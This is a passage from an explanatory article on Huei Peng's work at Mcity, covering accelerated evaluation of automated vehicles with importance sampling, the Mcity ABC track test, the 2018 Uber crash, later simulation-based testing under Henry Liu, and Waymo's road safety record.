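Peng was cautious about how soon driverless vehicles would arrive. In Vehicle Service Pros' *Vendor Newsmaker Q&A* (2019), he and his team expected them to come gradually, perhaps starting with freight trucks and with shuttles at airports, amusement parks and campuses. They thought sales to consumers would probably take some time. They also said connected and automated vehicles could cut deaths and injuries by as much as 90%. That figure is best read as an upper limit, because a computer that avoids human mistakes can still make its own. It is close to the federal estimate, which Peng cited in a 2016 article, that 94% of crashes involve human error. In the same article, he listed possible harms that the center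 was studying, including cyberattacks, loss of privacy and more driving overall.

Peng had two formal roles in Michigan's wider plans. He served on the state's mobility council for a year. In 2016 he also became a founding board member of the American Center for Mobility, a nonprofit building a proving ground much larger than Mcity on 335 acres at Willow Run, a former bomber factory site near Ann Arbor, as DBusiness' *American Center for Mobility Names CEO, Forms Board* reported. The center later became the first outside licensee of Mcity OS, software from Peng's last year as director that lets users design and repeat track tests over the internet.

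### Mcity after Peng

Peng's term ended on 31 December 2021, and Henry Liu took over the next day. At the same time, Mcity moved from the university's research office to the College of Engineering. Mcity (2021) expected the move to bring it more engineering resources. Liu planned to emphasize access and equity more, make greater use of mobility data and bring in more disciplines, according to Michigan Engineering's *Q&A with Henry Liu, Mcity's new director* (2022).

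The largest change has been to give academic researchers elsewhere in the country remote access to the track. In September 2022 The University Record announced $5.1 million from the National Science Foundation for remote testing. The resulting project, Mcity 2.0, added a digital layer to the physical site so that these researchers could run augmented reality tests through the cloud. In 2025 the university merged Mcity into its Transportation Research Institute and put Liu in charge of both. Mcity also joined M-air, a new partnership on drones and other low-flying aircraft.

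Companies can still rent the fenced site and use it in person, under a standard agreement that Mcity (2026) publishes. In August 2026, Mcity also offered on its website remote access, open-source tools and data for AI.

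## How did he want automated vehicles to be tested?

Peng wanted automated vehicles to face deliberately difficult situations on a closed track before they drove on public roads. His argument starts with how rarely people crash. In 2013 Americans drove 2.99 trillion miles and had 5.7 million police-reported crashes and 30,057 fatal ones. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, which Peng wrote with Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), converts these totals into one reported crash every 530,000 miles and one fatal crash every 99 million. At 14,012 miles a year, the average driver would have a reported crash about once every 38 years and a fatal one about once every 7,000.

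Miles driven on public roads also become outdated as evidence, because companies update their software during road tests and the newest version has driven only some of the miles credited to it. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016) pointed this out in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario*, another paper from Peng's circle.

### Fixed lists and worst cases

The usual alternative was a fixed list of track tests. Euro NCAP, the European car safety program, tested automatic emergency braking with a stationary, a slower and a braking car ahead. Such tests are quick and repeatable, but an engineer who knows the speeds and distances in advance can tune a car to pass them. Advance knowledge matters less in crash tests, where damage rises steadily with speed and a result at one speed is a fair guide to others. Peng (2019), in *Mcity ABC Test*, doubted that driving software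 behaved so predictably. It depends on several sensors, recognition programs and a computer with limited capacity, so a car might respond well when another vehicle cuts in ahead of it but badly if the speed or distance is slightly different.

Peng's group had earlier worked on worst-case evaluation, in which an optimization program searches for the maneuver that a vehicle handles worst. The search doesn't account for how likely that maneuver is, so a car that fails only in a once-a-century situation can look worse than one that fails in a situation drivers meet every month. Each design also has its own worst case, so the method can't serve as a common standard or help set a fair insurance rate. Peng still thought it was useful to a company looking for weaknesses in its own car.

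### Accelerated evaluation

Accelerated evaluation accounts for how likely events are in ordinary driving but skips most of the uneventful driving between them. Zhao, Peng and their co-authors began with naturalistic driving data from Ann Arbor, where 98 sedans carried a camera system that measured the distance to nearby vehicles. They found 403,581 lane changes in front of these cars and built their model from the 173,692 in which the other vehicle was slower. The model describes each cut-in by the other vehicle's speed, the gap it leaves, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The joint probability distribution of these three variables, $f$, describes how human drivers cut in. The researchers also simulated the automated car, which had adaptive cruise control and emergency braking.

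Drawing cut-ins from $f$ and counting the crashes would give the right answer, but slowly. Estimating a crash probability $\gamma$ to within 20%, with 80% confidence, takes about $41/\gamma$ runs, or enough to expect about 41 crashes. Importance sampling instead draws cut-ins from a riskier distribution $f^*$ and weights each result by $f/f^*$.

In an invented example, one cut-in in 1,000 is very tight, and the car crashes in a tenth of the tight ones and never otherwise. The crash probability is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary runs would produce about one crash. If the simulation makes half the cut-ins tight, 1,000 runs contain about 500 tight cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash gets the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, because tight cut-ins are 500 times too common in the sample. The weighted total is 0.1, and dividing it by 1,000 runs gives 1 in 10,000 again, but the estimate is now based on about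 50 crashes instead of one.

In general, for $n$ simulated cut-ins $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\gamma} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{f^*(x_i)},$$

where $I$ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, because $f^*$ cancels:

$$E_{f^*}\!\left[I\,\frac{f}{f^*}\right] = \int I(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{f^*(x)}\,f^*(x)\,dx = \int I(x)\,f(x)\,dx = \gamma.$$

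This works for any $f^*$ that includes every crash possible under $f$, but a poor choice wastes time. The ideal $f^*$ would contain only cut-ins that end in a crash, in their natural proportions. Every run would then have the weight $\gamma$, so a single run would give the answer. But constructing that distribution requires already knowing $\gamma$.

The cross-entropy method approaches the ideal in steps. Zhao and colleagues simulated a batch of cut-ins, picked out those that ended in the event of interest, and shifted the sampling distribution toward them, counting each by its weight. Then they repeated the process with a new batch. For conflicts, in which the car came within about 30 feet of the other vehicle's rear bumper, the search shortened the gaps and hardly changed the time to collision. For crashes, it mostly shortened the time to collision, the measure that triggered the simulated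 car's emergency brakes.

| Event | Ordinary driving needed (miles) | Accelerated simulation (miles) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | about 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | about 11,700 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | about 18,600 |

### Where the speed came from

Importance sampling accounts for only a factor of 16 in the first speed-up, since the conflict estimate took 364 accelerated simulations instead of 5,900 ordinary ones. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes, which can be done without importance sampling. The instrumented cars covered 7.64 miles for each relevant lane change, while the accelerated simulations averaged about 240 feet. The paper doesn't give this split, but it follows from the paper's figures.

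Importance sampling helps much more with rarer events. Using their refined version of the method, Huang and colleagues needed 7,840 runs to estimate the crash probability. They calculated that ordinary sampling would need 55 million, so the sampling alone reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 7,000.

The results cover one scenario, and only in simulation. The braking model was an approximation based on tests of a 2011 Volvo, and Zhao and colleagues warned that it might not represent production systems well. The weights correct for the choice of $f^*$ but not for errors in $f$. Almost all recorded lane changes are harmless, so a curve fitted to all of them can be badly off for the few dangerous ones, which determine the crash rate. Huang and colleagues fitted separate curves to different parts of the data for this reason. The run counts in the two papers imply crash probabilities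 of roughly 7 in a million and 0.7 in a million per cut-in. The curves may not explain this whole tenfold gap, since the simulated cars may also have differed, but the gap matters more than the 20% precision targeted in both papers.

### The 2017 white paper

Peng made much bolder claims to the public. In their 2017 white paper for Mcity, Zhao and Peng wrote that accelerated evaluation could cut testing by a factor of 300 to 100,000 and save up to 99.9% of the time and cost. In Mcity's *New way to test self-driving cars could cut 99.9% of validation costs* (2017), Peng said that even the largest existing efforts fell "woefully short" of what was needed.

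The range of 300 to 100,000 comes from a companion study of one car following another. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, reported a speed-up of 328 for conflicts, 112,000 for crashes and 135,000 for injuries. These ratios compare two sets of simulations. For crashes, 3,840 accelerated runs replaced 430 million ordinary ones. The accelerated runs also exposed a weakness that standard tests missed, which appears when the lead car speeds up, the automated car accelerates to catch up, and the lead car then brakes hard.

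The white paper's claim that 1,000 test miles "can yield the equivalent of" up to 100 million real ones is overstated. The equivalence holds only for estimating one kind of crash, in one maneuver, with one model of human behavior. The 1,000 miles include no cyclists or snow. Zhao and Peng acknowledged that they had tested only two scenarios and listed what was missing, including left turns, oncoming traffic, pedestrians, fog, hand signals and drivers who run red lights. They also said they needed far more data from real roads.

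The figure of 99.9% has less behind it. A thousandfold speed-up does save 99.9% of the miles, but it saves 99.9% of the money only if cost is proportional to miles. Zhao and Peng gave no budget for an accelerated test, which in their case depended on about two years of recordings from more than 2,800 vehicles. There is also a slip in their account of ordinary testing. They wrote that a car driven around the clock in a city would take over nine years to reach 100 million miles, but at their own rate of 600 miles a day it would reach about 2 million. (Mcity's press release has the right number, which makes their case stronger.)

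### The Uber crash and the missing check

On 18 March 2018, a prototype Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to the preliminary federal findings that Peng summarized, the sensors detected her six seconds before impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and with 1.3 seconds left it determined that the car needed to brake. The car's automatic emergency braking was off, and the safety operator had been watching videos on a phone.

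Peng objected that no rule required independent verification of automated vehicles, including Uber's, before road testing. In *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test*, Peng (2020) wrote that in many states any developer could apply to test on public roads and, once approved, do so with little oversight. The federal government asked for a safety report, but this was voluntary and few companies had submitted one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also focused on the lack of safety requirements for road testing, as well as the poor safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit.

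A track test might well have exposed the faulty classification, since Mcity's list includes a pedestrian in the road away from a crosswalk. Testers would have had to run it in the dark, as Peng recommended for any car meant to drive at night, and it could not have ensured that the operator watched the road.

Peng was less definite about who should impose the test. In the 2019 white paper he asked whether minimum standards should be compulsory, called a minimum-performance test before a planned federal pilot program "an excellent idea", and offered his own test as a possible voluntary standard. Metromode's *By creating safety best practices, Mcity builds public trust in AVs* reports that he was content to leave safety assessment to research and development without a government mandate. He seems to have cared more about having an independent check than about whether the law required it.

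### The Mcity ABC Test

The letters in ABC stand for accelerated evaluation, behavior competence and corner cases. Accelerated evaluation covers car following, lane changes and left turns, which are involved in seven of the ten most common crash situations between vehicles. The test cases are again drawn from recorded human driving, with more weight given to the risky ones.

To test behavior competence, Mcity's researchers and its leading member companies compiled 50 scenarios from lists by Waymo, other developers and Chinese authorities, so companies whose vehicles might take the test helped choose its contents. They judged 35 scenarios suitable for the Ann Arbor track and 16 relevant to slow shuttles on a fixed route. A corner case is a fixed test at the edge of the conditions a vehicle is built for, such as a pedestrian running out from behind an obstruction while the car is at top speed.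 A tester might also target a known weakness by putting a black car in front of a camera-dependent vehicle at night. Few companies would tell Peng which cases were hardest for their vehicles.

To keep developers from tuning their vehicles to the test, Peng proposed drawing the exact cases at random and keeping them secret. Each vehicle would get the same number of easy, moderate and hard cases. He set the difficulty boundaries using data from 107 drivers, who braked harder than 0.23 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity) in 1% of their slowdowns, harder than 0.41 g in 0.1% and harder than 0.65 g in 0.01%. He paired these thresholds with reaction times of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

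A car traveling at 25 miles per hour, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 0.65 g, needs about 12 meters to stop. If a pedestrian steps into its lane and stands still any closer than that, Peng's scheme would rule out the case as impossible. The other two boundaries are at about 20 and 34 meters, so a pedestrian 15 meters away is a hard case and one 25 meters away is a moderate one. Well beyond that, the case becomes trivial because the car doesn't need to react.

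Peng wanted to grade safety as pass or fail because he would allow no trade-offs on it. A separate score of up to five stars would measure "roadmanship", a term he took from the RAND Corporation for driving safely without creating hazards and responding well to hazards created by others. He explained the need for this score in *Why and How Automated Vehicles Can Drive Like People*. A car that keeps braking for no visible reason annoys its passengers and endangers the driver behind. For left turns across traffic, he used about 2,000 turns recorded at one intersection, where every driver refused gaps shorter than 3 seconds and took gaps longer than 7.5 seconds. A car that waited for a 12-second gap would be safe, but it would lose stars for holding up traffic.

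Mcity first demonstrated the test online in June 2021, with seven of the 50 scenarios, according to the University of Michigan's *First demonstration of Mcity’s test concept for highly automated vehicles*. They included a highway merge, a roundabout, a car door opening and a deer beyond a blind curve. In the pedestrian scenario, the vehicle stopped barely in time to avoid hitting anyone. Peng used the near miss to explain why avoiding a crash isn't enough, and suggested also scoring efficiency, obedience to traffic law, path tracking and smoothness. The university published no scores. The event showed that a crew could stage the scenarios, but it did not establish that the test separates safe vehicles from unsafe ones.

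### Can a track test be good enough?

Peng acknowledged that no list of scenarios is complete, and he expected his own to grow. Mcity (2019) presented the test as one of three kinds of evidence, along with simulation and road testing. Peng also thought the usual road statistics were easy to manipulate. He cited a General Motors report that some situations occurred up to 40 times as often per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a company could build an impressive record by choosing easy streets.

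Peng conceded that a track with controlled weather would be too expensive, so he suggested running the scenarios by day and night and testing the sensors separately in rain and snow. That would miss failures that occur only during a difficult maneuver in bad weather. Simulation would be cheaper, but he excluded it from the test because developers used incompatible software and were reluctant to share it.

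The most convincing part of Peng's proposal is that companies wouldn't know the test cases in advance, so they couldn't tune their vehicles to them. They would have to prepare for the whole range of cases, which is what the public would want.

The number of runs is a more serious problem, and Peng never quite dealt with it. Accelerated evaluation took hundreds of simulated runs to estimate conflicts and thousands to estimate crashes, far more than can be done on a track. The ABC Test could therefore identify a bad vehicle but not measure the crash rate of a good one. Peng's own illustration used 30 cut-ins, and a car that fails one in 20 would still pass all 30 about a fifth of the time.

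### Learned traffic and a two-part test

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who is now at Tsinghua University, extended importance sampling from single maneuvers to whole streets of traffic. They use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the simulated vehicles around the test car to make dangerous moves at the moments that matter most. Weighting then recovers the true rates, as in Peng's method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the same kind of learning to adapt the test environment.

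Mcity now combines this with a test derived from the behavior competence test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used both to test the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe. Tinghan Wang had worked with Peng on a follow-up to the ABC Test. The competency test, which resembles a driver's license exam, covered 14 skills at several levels of risk, and a single collision meant failing that skill. In the second test, the software drove around a simulated Mcity about 3,500 times, in traffic whose human drivers crashed at almost exactly the real Michigan rate.

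The software passed 6 of the 14 skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. It passed cut-ins and car following, the two scenarios behind the 2017 white paper, without a collision, so a test limited to them would have revealed no problems. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, the software hit them in 79% of cases. These results strongly support Peng's later insistence on testing a wide range of scenarios.

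The street simulation also revealed faults that no one had thought to look for. At one small roundabout, the software sometimes froze after steering around an entering car, and its developers fixed the bug once they heard about it. But Liu and colleagues gave the software the true positions of everything around it, so the simulation didn't test whether it could detect its surroundings.

On the real track, a Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software stopped properly in all ten cases, five with a car turning left across its path and five with a child-sized dummy. Ten cases are too few to show that it does so reliably, since a car that failed one case in five would still pass all ten about 11% of the time. Liu and colleagues correctly presented the trial as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help.

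### Rules and road records

Liu has been more direct than Peng was about regulation. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2024), he called for a national driver's test that automated vehicles would have to pass before using public roads. Congress has been considering a different approach. The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) describes a proposed act that would override state laws on the design and performance of automated vehicles and require manufacturers to submit safety cases, which are documented arguments that a vehicle is safe. Because the manufacturer writes the safety case, even a rigorous one would leave the gap that Peng complained about unless someone independent also tested the vehicle.

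Waymo has collected the road evidence that once looked impractical. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver. The company reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, so chance can't explain the difference, though a poor choice of human benchmark could explain some of it. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

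Peng and Zhao were therefore too pessimistic about how many miles a fleet could accumulate. The evidence on deaths is still limited, because at the 2013 national rate human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes in 271 million miles. The record also came from carrying passengers on public roads, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether to allow a new company's first car onto them.

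A good average can also hide a rare situation that the car handles badly. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Since there were no collisions, the episode would barely affect a crash rate. A track crew could stage a closed lane and a parked patrol car in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought to include them in the test.
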